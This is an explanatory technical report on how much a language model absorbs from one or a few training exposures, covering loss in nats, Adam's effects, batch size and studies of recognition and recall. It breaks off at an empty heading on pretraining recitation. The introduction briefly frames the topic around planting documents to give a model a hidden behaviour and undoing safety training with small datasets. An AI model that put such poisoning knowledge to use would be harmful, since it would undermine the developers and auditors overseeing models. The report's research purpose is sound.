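# How quickly a language model absorbs content it sees once or twice

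## What it means for a model to absorb a text

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It learns to do this through training, in which a program runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Each text changes the weights a little. When a model trains on a text only once or a few times, the size of that change affects whether the model can recite private letters from its training data and how many planted documents an attacker needs to give it a hidden behaviour. Developers also want to know how easily a small dataset can undo a model's safety training, and auditors want to know whether they could detect such a change.

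These questions have different answers, partly because "absorbing" a text can mean anything from a tiny shift in probabilities to a change in how the model responds to unrelated requests. To tell these apart, we need some terms from training.

### Tokens, loss and nats

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes training as repeating this prediction over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

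Here is an invented sentence, about thirty tokens long:

> In 1931 the keeper of the Port Ellery lighthouse, Odile Marsh, painted the tower green to settle a bet with her brother.

Suppose that after "painted the tower" a model gives "white" a probability of 0.30 and "green" a probability of 0.02. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that really follows, so it is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The loss on a whole text of *n* tokens is the average over its positions:

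$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and $x_j$ for the *j*-th token.

A loss of $L$ nats corresponds to a probability of $e^{-L}$. A loss of 3 nats per token means that the model gave the true tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.05, or one in twenty. If the loss drops by $d$ nats, this average probability is multiplied by $e^d$. A drop of 0.01 nats therefore raises it by about 1%, a drop of 0.1 raises it by about 10.5%, and a drop of 0.69 doubles it. These increases are relative, so a 1% gain takes the probability of "green" from 0.02 to 0.0202, not to 0.03.

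Small drops add up over a text. If the loss on the lighthouse sentence falls by 0.05 nats per token, the total over thirty tokens is 1.5 nats, and the sentence as a whole becomes about four and a half times as likely. That can sound dramatic or negligible depending on which figure one quotes. (Some papers report loss in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program draws a batch of texts, computes the loss on each, and works out the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights the other way. For a batch of *B* texts of equal length, the simplest version of the rule is

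$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. Current optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, but they also work from the average over the batch. In this report, an exposure to a text is one training step on a batch that contains it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion weights, whose training data and code are all public. The smaller one used batches of 4 million tokens. Its learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then fell to a tenth of that. The lighthouse sentence would fill about one part in 130,000 of such a batch. In a small later run with eight short texts to a batch, it would fill about an eighth. The effect of one exposure therefore depends on the other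 texts in the batch and on the learning rate at that moment.

### Pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning

Pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, uses general text, mostly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin define fine-tuning as running further training passes on a pretrained model using new data. This data is usually a much smaller set chosen for a purpose, such as legal documents or examples of following instructions. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, also happens in this later part of the process.

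Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning and that mixes specialised text, such as code and mathematics, with some general text.

The stages of training differ enormously in size. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens, mid-training used 100 billion, and a further stage to accustom the model to long documents used 50 billion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for all later training across the Olmo 3 family. Some of that is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours those that score well. A user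 who fine-tunes a downloaded model may have only a few hundred examples.

The stage also affects how much training follows an exposure. Trillions of tokens of other text may follow an exposure in the middle of pretraining and weaken its effect, whereas no further training follows one at the very end of fine-tuning.

### Why most pretraining text comes up only a few times

One full pass through a dataset is an epoch. For years, developers of large models did not complete even one, because they had more text than their computing budgets allowed them to train on. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of about 500 billion. Orhan (2023) points out in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* that GPT-3 therefore trained on the average text less than once, although the developers sampled some parts of the collection up to 3.4 times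 and others only 0.4 times. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), most models before 2024 trained for a single epoch, and early studies discouraged repetition because it seemed to promote memorisation and worsen performance on new text.

Good text has since become scarce relative to computing power, so developers repeat more of it, though still sparingly because the returns diminish. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model that made four passes over its data ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw fresh text throughout, and about four epochs became a rule of thumb. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimate that a token in its second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after roughly four to ten epochs, and later when the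 training budget is large for the model's size.

Olmo 3 saw most of the web pages in its deduplicated collection zero times during pretraining. Removing duplicates cut the collection from 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, and only about a third of those went into the pretraining mixture. The best pages could appear in the mixture up to seven times, and the model trained on it for at most one pass.

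Deduplication, however, removes repeated text and leaves facts that are repeated in different words. A model may see a particular article about the French Revolution once and the date 1789 many thousands of times. If a fact appears in only one document, such as the colour of the Port Ellery lighthouse, the model sees the fact as many times as it sees the document. Researchers who want to know how many times a model has seen a fact have to invent one of this kind.

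### The older expectation of slow learning

People who worked with neural networks would once have been surprised that a few exposures might leave any usable trace. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) gave the classic explanation in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, where they regarded slow learning as useful. If each exposure changes the weights only slightly, the peculiarities of single items tend to cancel out while what the items have in common accumulates. In their rerun of an earlier simulation, a small network needed 500 epochs to sort eight plants and animals into a sensible hierarchy.

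When the finished network trained only on penguins, which swim and cannot fly, it learned the new facts faster but began to attribute the same properties to other animals. This is a mild case of what psychologists call catastrophic interference, the loss of old knowledge during concentrated new training. Mixing the penguins in with the other training examples avoided most of the damage but took much longer.

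For decades, researchers expected neural networks to learn each example slowly. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) proposed a way around this, but still described ordinary training examples as having to be "slowly learnt by the model into its parameters". In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) recall that image classifiers took many epochs to learn what any one picture looked like.

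The argument may not fully apply to language models. The small network in the 1995 simulation began from random weights and had to learn everything at once. A pretrained language model already encodes English grammar and a good deal about lighthouses, so the only new content in the Port Ellery sentence is a name, a year, a colour and a bet. McClelland later qualified the original theory in a similar way, using simulations in which a network quickly learned new information consistent with its existing knowledge, without disrupting what it had already learned. This makes fast learning plausible for language models, though the measured speed depends on the test.

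### Five yardsticks

The weakest sign of absorption is a lower loss on the text. For example, the model's loss on the lighthouse sentence might fall from 3.00 nats per token before an exposure to 2.95 afterwards. But training on any decent English prose might have lowered it too, especially early in pretraining, when the model is improving generally.

A model passes a recognition test if it gives a text it has seen a lower loss than a comparable unseen text, which Orhan calls a foil. The test is harder when the foil is the same sentence with "bet" changed to "wager" than when it is an unrelated sentence. Some sentences are more predictable than others whether or not a model has trained on them, and a model that retained nothing of either text would pass on a single pair half the time by luck. A sound test therefore uses many pairs and randomly chooses which text in each pair to train on.

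Recall is a stricter test than a drop in loss. The tester supplies "In 1931 the keeper of the Port Ellery lighthouse, Odile Marsh," and the model must continue word for word to the end. A model's loss can drop and still be far too high for this. At 2.95 nats per token, the chance of producing a given fifteen-token ending by random sampling is about one in 10¹⁹. Testers usually make the model output its most probable token each time, which is easier because the true token only has to rank first. It is certain to rank first if its probability is above one half, meaning a loss below 0.69 nats. Recitation is also harder because the model continues from its own output, so one wrong word can lead to more errors, whereas a program computing loss always supplies the true preceding tokens.

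A model may recite the sentence and still fail to use the fact in new wording. To check for this, the tester asks "What colour was the lighthouse that Odile Marsh looked after?" or, harder, "Who once painted a lighthouse green over a bet?" Neither question repeats the original sequence of words, so being able to continue the sentence from its opening doesn't help the model answer. Some correct answers of "green" will be lucky guesses, so the tester should also put the question to a reference model, which is the same in other respects but never trained on the text.

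The last measure is whether the text changes the model's behaviour on other subjects. Suppose a user asks for a story set in a fishing village and mentions neither Port Ellery nor Odile Marsh. If the model now makes the lighthouses in such stories green noticeably more often than the reference model does, the sentence has affected more than the model's responses about its own subject. The same measure applies, with more at stake, when someone trains a model on a few examples of complying with harmful requests and then finds that it complies with other harmful requests as well.

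These measures are ordered roughly from easy to hard, but nothing in the mathematics requires a model to meet them in that order. Training on a batch of similar examples could push a model towards a general habit without enabling it to recite any of them. A tester can also apply each measure twice, once right after the exposure and again after further training on other text. Retention is the share of the initial gain that remains at the second test.

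### Counting examples and counting exposures

Ten examples trained for five epochs make fifty exposures, five to each example. So do fifty examples trained once, and so does one example trained fifty times. If a batch holds up to ten different examples, the three runs look like this:

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Exposures per example | Total exposures | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
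| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A paper could describe all three runs as learning from "a small amount of data", but they test different things. The run with fifty examples shows what single exposures do when many of them push the model in a similar direction. The run with one example shows how much very narrow content can change a model when it is repeated many times, and it involves ten times as many weight updates as either of the others.

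Many claims about "learning from one example" count distinct examples and give the number of exposures only in a table of settings. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* defines one-shot learning as learning a class from a single labelled example, without limiting how often training may use that example. Others use nearly the same words for the opposite case, in which a model sees many examples once each. The title of Howard and Whitaker's article refers to a single example, but they meant the lasting effect that one exposure to each of a large set of exam questions might have.

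"Few-shot" also commonly describes the use of examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model at the time of use. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes the model's output without changing its weights. An example in the prompt therefore doesn't count as exposure in the sense that matters here, however well the model imitates it.

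## What one training step does to one text

The gradient of the loss on a text gives, for each weight in the model, the rate at which that loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. A training step changes all the weights at once. Multiplying each rate by the change in its weight and adding up the products gives an estimate of how much the step changes the loss on the text. This sum is the inner product of the gradient and the list of weight changes.

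### A first approximation

Let $u$ be the weight update, meaning the list of amounts that a training step subtracts from the weights. For a small step,

$$\ell(x;\theta-u)-\ell(x;\theta)\;\approx\;-\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta)\cdot u$$

The loss on a text *x* falls if the update points broadly the same way as a gradient-descent step on *x* alone, and rises if it points broadly the opposite way. If the two are at right angles, the weights change but the loss on *x* stays about the same.

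Under the simplest training rule, the update is the learning rate times the average gradient of the batch. If *x* is one of *B* texts in the batch, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the *i*-th text, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta\ell(x)\;\approx\;-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\|g_x\|^2+\sum_{i\neq x} g_x\cdot g_i\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the text's effect on itself. It is a squared length and cannot be negative, so to this approximation a text's own contribution always lowers its loss. The sum is the effect of the other texts in the batch, which can raise or lower the loss. A novel about lighthouse keepers might help the model predict the Port Ellery sentence, while a travel guide that describes many white towers would make "green" less likely.

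The sum remains when *x* is not in the batch, which is why a model's loss can fall on a text it has never seen. The basic measurement in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on these one-step effects, is the change in a model's confidence on one example after it learns another.

The self-term also differs greatly between texts. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses this difference to predict which texts a model will memorise, by taking one gradient step on a text and recording how far its loss drops. Some of the texts the model later memorised already had a low loss, and others started with a higher loss that dropped faster.

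A first-order estimate is good for reasoning about one training step but unreliable over a whole run, because it treats the gradient as fixed while the weights move. The gradient actually changes, and the errors add up over many steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left single examples out of single training steps, reran the rest of training, and compared the true change in loss with a first-order estimate carried through all the later steps. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the rank correlation between the estimated and true changes was 0.67 at a very low learning rate and 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher.

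### The exact version

For a single step there is a way to remove the error. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, replace the gradient at the starting point with its average along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Average slope times distance is exactly the change in height, so the approximation becomes an equation. They build on a theorem from *ExPLAIND* (2025), which covers AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the averaged gradient,

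$$\ell(x;\theta_{\text{new}})-\ell(x;\theta)\;=\;-\sum_{\rho}\;\|\Phi(x)\|\;\|u^{\rho}\|\;\cos\!\big(\Phi(x),u^{\rho}\big)$$

The sum includes every part of the update. Each text in the batch contributes one part, gradients left over from earlier steps contribute another, and the last comes from weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight towards zero.

The factor $\|\Phi(x)\|$ is the text's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss changes when the weights change. When a text has high sensitivity, its loss drops easily, but other updates can also easily disturb it. The second factor, $\|u^{\rho}\|$, is the size of that part of the update.

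The cosine measures how closely the part of the update aligns with the text's averaged gradient. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so a cosine of 0.1 is thousands of times larger than chance would give.

### What Adam adds

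Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. In the notation of Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, with $g_t$ as the batch gradient at step *t*,

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

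where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Common settings are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.95 to 0.98 for $\beta_2$.

The first average, momentum, spreads the effect of a batch over later steps. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, a batch's gradient has a weight of 10% in its own step, 9% in the next, 8.1% in the one after, and so on. The model has received about half of the gradient's total contribution after seven steps and over 99% after fifty. A test right after the step that includes a text would therefore measure only a fraction of the text's effect.

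Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, studied this delay by comparing pairs of training runs that differed in a single gradient and then used identical batches. In small artificial systems, the part of the disturbance that entered the weights directly had its largest effect about 6 steps later, the part stored in the momentum after about 16 steps, and the part stored in the average of squared gradients after about 26. They repeated the test over eight steps on three models from Pythia, a family of open models. In 65 of 72 cases, a linear calculation correctly predicted whether the largest effect would raise or lower the loss.

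Momentum also makes the order of examples matter more. With momentum, shuffling the same few batches changes the result in proportion to the learning rate, rather than to its square, as Sweeney (2026) showed in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. This change can be large enough for one shuffle to reverse a close comparison between two fine-tuned models, which is a good reason to distrust single-run results about single examples.

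Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ amplifies gradients that are unusually large for their weight. Suppose a text's gradient is 1 for each of two weights, and recent gradients have averaged about 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Plain gradient descent would move both weights equally, but Adam moves the second ten times as far as the first. If few texts use a weight, perhaps because it handles a rare word, the first text that uses it causes an outsized update to that weight. A text with a large gradient has little extra effect if every recent batch had large gradients for the same weights.

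*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) attributed plain gradient descent's slowness on text to its poor progress on rare tokens, which Adam learned much faster. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that plain gradient descent doesn't have this problem when batches are small, so the rarity of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

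Muon, a newer optimiser, reshapes the momentum of each weight matrix as a whole and seems to go further in the same direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports more even learning of rare associations. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon memorised scrambled text, which they could only learn by rote, earlier and more accurately than models fine-tuned with AdamW or plain gradient descent, but they memorised less on ordinary text. How much a model absorbs from one exposure therefore depends partly on its optimiser.

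Estimates of an example's effect also depend on the optimiser. Deng and colleagues found that formulas derived for plain gradient descent ranked the effects of examples much less accurately than formulas that follow AdamW's two averages. For GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.48 for the gradient descent formulas and 0.84 for the AdamW ones. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites a finding that scores without Adam's correction tend to pick out long examples with large gradients instead of the influential ones.

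### Why some rare texts stay memorised

Eichin and colleagues applied their decomposition to Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, focusing on the 1-billion-weight model. They called a 64-token sequence memorised if the finished model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly. They split the memorised sequences into "recited" ones, which occur more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" ones, which occur at most five times. Two control groups consisted of sequences with similar numbers of copies that the model could not recall.

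The groups differed most clearly in self-alignment, the alignment between a text's averaged gradient and its own part of the update. For most of training, it was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. Under plain gradient descent with a tiny step, every text would score 1. The scores are probably lower because Adam's division stretches the update along some weights and shrinks it along others, turning it away from the gradient. In the two-weight example above, this lowers the cosine to 0.77. If so, memorised texts are those whose part of the update stays closest in direction to their gradient after the rescaling.

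Other training data also affected the groups differently. From about step 256, updates from the rest of the batch increasingly pointed against the recited texts. In effect, ordinary training kept overwriting these texts, and each new copy restored what was lost. For the recollected texts, updates from other data stayed almost at right angles to the directions that mattered, so a few exposures could be enough.

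That explains how a model can retain a rare text, but not why it memorised one rare text and not another. The controls were also nearly orthogonal to other updates. They differed from the recollected texts in self-alignment, but the gap between 0.25 and 0.18 is modest for averages over 32 texts per group. "At most five copies" also means that the model may have seen some of the texts more than once.

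The researchers simulated each update by inserting the text into a fresh batch at each checkpoint and calculating the result. Pythia's public checkpoints do not include Adam's running averages, so they estimated the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences and left out momentum. The results describe what an exposure would do at many points in training, but they do not track the effects of any actual exposure through later training.

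A second test gives some reason to trust them. The 1-billion-weight model stopped reproducing the memorised texts when about two in 100,000 of its weights, chosen for their influence on those texts, were set to zero. Its loss on the controls rose only modestly.

### One row in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026) followed real exposures in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each batch had 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch and then continued training as usual.

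The replacement row had a 194-token passage in the middle of a fixed context. In eight runs, the passage was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist said to have recorded with the Beatles. In another eight, it was about Jimmie Nicol, a real musician who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. Eight runs received random keyboard characters, and the remaining eight kept their original row. Each set of four runs that shared a random seed had identical weights until step 200 and trained on the same data in the same order afterwards.

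Fifty steps after the exposure, the models that had seen the Harrington passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the Nicol passage, by 0.039 nats per token. On the Nicol passage, the models that had seen it were better by 0.044 nats per token. Both differences held for all eight seeds. Each token was about 4% more likely on average. Over the Harrington passage's 194 tokens, the gain adds up to about 7.5 nats, which makes the whole passage nearly 2,000 times as likely, though the models would still have been very far from recalling it.

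By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either gain. The evidence of forgetting is better for the Harrington passage than for the Nicol passage. With eight seeds, they could reliably have detected a final difference of 0.025 nats for Harrington, so they would have detected the original gain of 0.039 if it had lasted. For Nicol, the threshold was 0.079 nats, above the original gain of 0.044, so they could have missed the gain even if it had not faded at all. They added these measurements after planning the study. A model this small, exposed to the passages this early in training, may be a poor guide to larger ones. Eichin and colleagues found that the overwriting weakened with size in the Pythia models.

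Replacing any row changed the course of a run slightly, and the resulting difference could look like learning. When models with a replaced row were compared with the same-seed run that kept its original row, the largest final difference, 0.052 nats, was for a passage that the model had never seen. Comparing a model that saw the Harrington passage with another model that had also received a replacement row removed this shared drift.

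### Why few tokens can make up more of the gradient

The passage made up 194 of the 261,888 tokens the model predicted in that batch, or 0.074%, and the whole row made up 0.39%. Yet replacing the row changed the batch gradient by about 2.2% of the gradient's length.

| What differs between two runs | Share of the batch's tokens | Change in the batch gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The whole row | 0.39% | 2.2% |
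| The 194-token passage alone | 0.074% | about 0.7% |

The second figure in the last column follows from the angle that Speck and Shepard report between the changes that the two prose passages caused. In both cases, the share of the gradient is several times the share of the tokens.

The reason is that gradients partly cancel when training averages them. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, give the standard formula for the expected squared length of a batch gradient:

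$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{batch}}\|^2=\|G\|^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

Here $G$ is the gradient averaged over all possible data, the direction that texts have in common, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ measures how widely the gradients of individual texts scatter around it. This scatter adds $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ to the expected squared length of a single text's gradient, but only $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/256$ for a batch of 256, because unrelated directions mostly cancel when averaged.

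Speck and Shepard's numbers fit this. The inserted row's gradient had a length of about 2.15, compared with about 0.48 for the averaged batch gradient. Dividing 2.15 by 256 gives 0.0084, which is 1.75% of the batch gradient's length and over four times the row's share of the tokens. The swap also removed the old row's contribution, which brings the total change to around 2.2%.

These percentages can add up to more than 100% because the rows' contributions partly cancel. If every row contributed 1.75%, the 256 rows would total nearly 450%, most of which would cancel. The change from the new row was almost at right angles to the rest of the gradient and altered its total length by only about 0.1%. But the first-order rule depends on the part of the update that lies along a text's own gradient. Few other rows push in the direction of the Gizmo Harrington row's gradient, so that row supplies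 most of the update in that direction.

The ratio $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\|G\|^2$ is the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) proposed as a guide to choosing batch sizes. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the shared direction and the scatter contribute equally to the gradient's squared length. Aach and colleagues measured noise scales of up to about a million tokens in GPT-style models with at most 1 billion weights. In batches well below the noise scale, the gradient is mostly scatter, and a row's share of its length approaches one over the square root of the number of rows, or about 6% for 256 rows.

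Adam's rescaling is a large part of why this produces a measurable gain. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate of 0.0006, the self-term for the row would be 0.0006 × 2.15² / 256, or about 0.00001 nats. The gain on the passage was thousands of times larger. A gradient of length 0.48 over 124 million weights averages only about 0.00004 per weight, and Adam makes the update much larger by dividing by numbers that small.

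### Small batches give each example more weight

The factor $1/B$ in the first-order rule suggests that an example in a batch of 16 should have far more effect than one in a batch of thousands. *TRAP* (2026), a study of private information in fine-tuning data, used the smallest possible batch, giving each example its own training step. On MedCase, a dataset of cases, one pass of these single-example steps produced as much memorisation as seventy passes in batches of 16 at the same learning rate.

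The same experiment on essays had the opposite result. The model memorised little of the sensitive details from a single step on a whole essay, and more from several epochs in batches of eight. The details were only a few tokens in a long document, and the rest of a text can dilute a detail just as the rest of a batch can.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) mixed invented facts into the further pretraining of small models, normally in batches of 32 sequences. Raising the batch size to 1,024 while keeping the number of invented sequences per batch fixed cut their share of the data to about 0.1%, which reduced their influence on each step.

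Adam reduces the effect of batch size. A smaller batch has a noisier gradient, which raises the average of squares that Adam divides by. If the gradient were pure noise, cutting the batch from 16 to 1 would increase an example's push fourfold instead of sixteenfold. Developers commonly lower the learning rate by about half for every fourfold cut in batch size, which could cancel this increase. Fine-tuning also often uses low learning rates. Deng and colleagues, for example, used rates for their Llama model that were at least a hundred times lower than Speck and Shepard's. An example in a small fine-tuning batch has more influence than it would in a large one at the same learning rate, but not necessarily more than it had in pretraining.

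Batch size has a less predictable effect on what remains at the end of training. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models with 1 billion weights recited less when trained on the same amount of data in smaller batches, mainly from texts they had seen more than 32 times. Smaller batches mean more steps for the same data, and later steps, which the one-step rule doesn't cover, can undo the stronger effect a text had in its own step.

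### Weights can move far while the model barely changes

Right after the exposure, Speck and Shepard's paired models were almost identical. The distance between the weights of a Harrington model and its unaltered counterpart was 1.4 after 50 steps, 8.7 after 100, and 237 by the end of training, long after the gain on the passage had become undetectable. On average, the models with a replacement row ended up 44% as far from their counterparts as two models that started from different random weights were from each other.

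Once two models differ slightly, the same batch produces slightly different gradients in each, and the next update separates them further. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single weight very early in training was enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge. The same change had much less effect later in training, and pretrained models were usually far more stable than new ones.

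But distance is a poor measure of how differently two models behave. Under the first-order rule, a change in the weights affects the loss on a text only to the extent that it lines up with that text's gradient, and a great many directions in a network line up with the gradients of hardly any texts. To test whether two finished models had settled on different solutions, Speck and Shepard mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on unseen text. If the solutions differ, the mixtures in the middle perform badly. For models with different random seeds, the loss rose by as much as 4.9 nats above a straight line between the losses of the two original models. For a model with a replacement row and its counterpart, it rose by 0.15 nats, or 3% as much.

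The final weights also moved almost the same distance whether the model had read the Harrington passage, the Nicol passage or the random characters.

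## Recognising and reciting a text after one, two or three exposures

The single exposure that Speck and Shepard followed made each token of a passage about 4% more likely, far too little for a model to recite it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences can have a much larger effect. After one exposure to each sentence, a model can usually distinguish it from a near-copy, and after three it can often complete it word for word. Yet studies of pretraining have found that models usually need many copies of a text to recite it exactly. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how researchers trained the models, when they tested them and what they counted as remembering.

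### Six tests of recognition

Orhan collected 6,007 sentences from blog posts recent enough that none of the models in the study had trained on them. Each run drew 600 study sentences and 600 foils at random, trained a pretrained model on the study sentences for one, two or three epochs, and then compared the model's losses on study texts and foils. The 19 models had between 125 million and 13 billion weights. Orhan also varied the type of text:

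| Study text | Foil |
|---|---|
| Blog sentence | Unrelated blog sentence |
| Blog sentence | Paraphrase of the same sentence |
| Blog sentence | Same sentence with one word changed to a synonym |
| 25 random words | 25 other random words |
| 25 random words | Blog sentence |
| Blog sentence with its words and letters scrambled | The original sentence |

Almost all the models were very accurate on all six tests after one exposure, and all were close to perfect after two. They easily beat the people in a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard, from which Orhan took the design and the number of sentences.

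The test with unrelated sentences is good evidence of memory for particular texts, because loss fell on the study sentences and stayed the same on the foils. The test of random words against blog sentences is harder to interpret. The models initially had much lower loss on ordinary sentences, and a single exposure to the random lists reversed this. But their loss on ordinary sentences also rose, so the reversal partly reflects a general shift towards predicting random words. Testing studied lists against new lists avoids this problem, and the models passed that test too.

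In the paraphrase and synonym tests, the models always trained on the blogger's sentence, and an OpenAI model wrote the foils. If the blogger's wording was already more predictable than the foil, a model could have scored above 50% without training on it.

### Recall and how quickly it fades

For the recall test, Orhan gave each model the first half of a study sentence and had it generate the rest, using the most probable token at each step. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models did very well on ordinary sentences but were near chance on random words and scrambled strings. After three, most models had near-perfect recall of ordinary sentences, and the best ones did well on the random material too.

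Models learned a few sentences after only one exposure. In a BLOOM model with 7 billion weights, these sentences were shorter than average but had been no more predictable to the model beforehand.

Fast learning did not depend on extensive pretraining. Orhan trained a copy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from scratch on 143 million tokens, or 0.04% of the original's training data. The copy performed much like the original on recognition and recall, and slightly better on some of the random material. This counts against the idea that a model can learn a sentence quickly only because it has already learned so much about the language and the world.

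These results show what models can do under favourable conditions. Orhan used about 20,000 runs to search for the learning rates and batch sizes that produced the best memory, though a wide range of settings gave similar results.

To measure retention, Orhan exposed the original GPT-J to the study sentences three times and then trained it on sentences from news articles. Recall fell steeply over the first ten or so updates and slowly after that. Recall of random words and scrambled strings was at chance after about ten updates, but recall of ordinary sentences was still above chance after 100,000 updates, when the model could recite some of them almost perfectly.

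Recognition lasted much better than recitation. Long after the model could no longer recite a random list, it still gave that list a lower loss than an unseen one. Recognition dropped sharply only in the two tests that compared random text with ordinary sentences, where the news articles made all ordinary sentences more probable. Orhan did not test retention after one or two exposures.

### Sudden drops in the loss

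Howard and Whitaker noticed fast learning by accident while fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the start of the third, but was nearly flat within each of those epochs. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 0.45, 0.61 and over 0.82 for the correct prediction. A training program computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights, so the loss in the second epoch reflects a single earlier exposure.

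They first suspected a bug in their software library. But other people had seen the same drops with their own training programs, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Whitaker then ran a control experiment on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. One run made three passes through 5,000 examples, and the other made one pass through 15,000 different examples. Only the run with repeated examples had sudden drops. With eight examples to a batch, about 625 training steps separated one exposure from the next, so the gain must have lasted for hundreds of steps.

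The best evidence came from an experiment that varied the learning rate within each epoch. The rate rose from near zero over the first tenth of the epoch and then gradually fell. Every batch came at the same point in the second epoch as in the first. That time, the loss stayed high for the first batches, which the model had originally seen at a very low learning rate, and fell sharply at the batches it had seen at a high rate. The loss rose near the end of the epoch, where the rate had again been low the first time. A bug triggered by the start of a new epoch should have lowered the loss immediately.

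The loss on a batch therefore depended on how far the weights moved when the model last trained on it, as expected if the model was memorising. The learning rate was also falling at the end of the second epoch, but that does not normally make the training loss rise.

Howard and Whitaker measured only the average loss on many examples, so the sudden drops do not show that the model could recite a question. It may have learned only the right answers and not the exact wording. On unseen questions, the loss rose as the model became overconfident, although in one run its accuracy kept improving. They suggest that learning is fast because pretraining leaves a model in a region where the loss changes smoothly, which lets Adam take large steps, but they did not test this.

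A stepped loss curve alone would be weak evidence of memorisation. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, trained small language models from scratch and also saw the loss drop at the start of each epoch, though it then gradually rose. They attributed this partly to Adam and partly to reshuffling, which repeats some examples very soon after their last exposure. The pattern nearly disappeared when they kept the examples in a fixed order. Reshuffling cannot explain the result of Howard and Whitaker's learning-rate experiment, which used a fixed order.

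### Reciting text from pretraining

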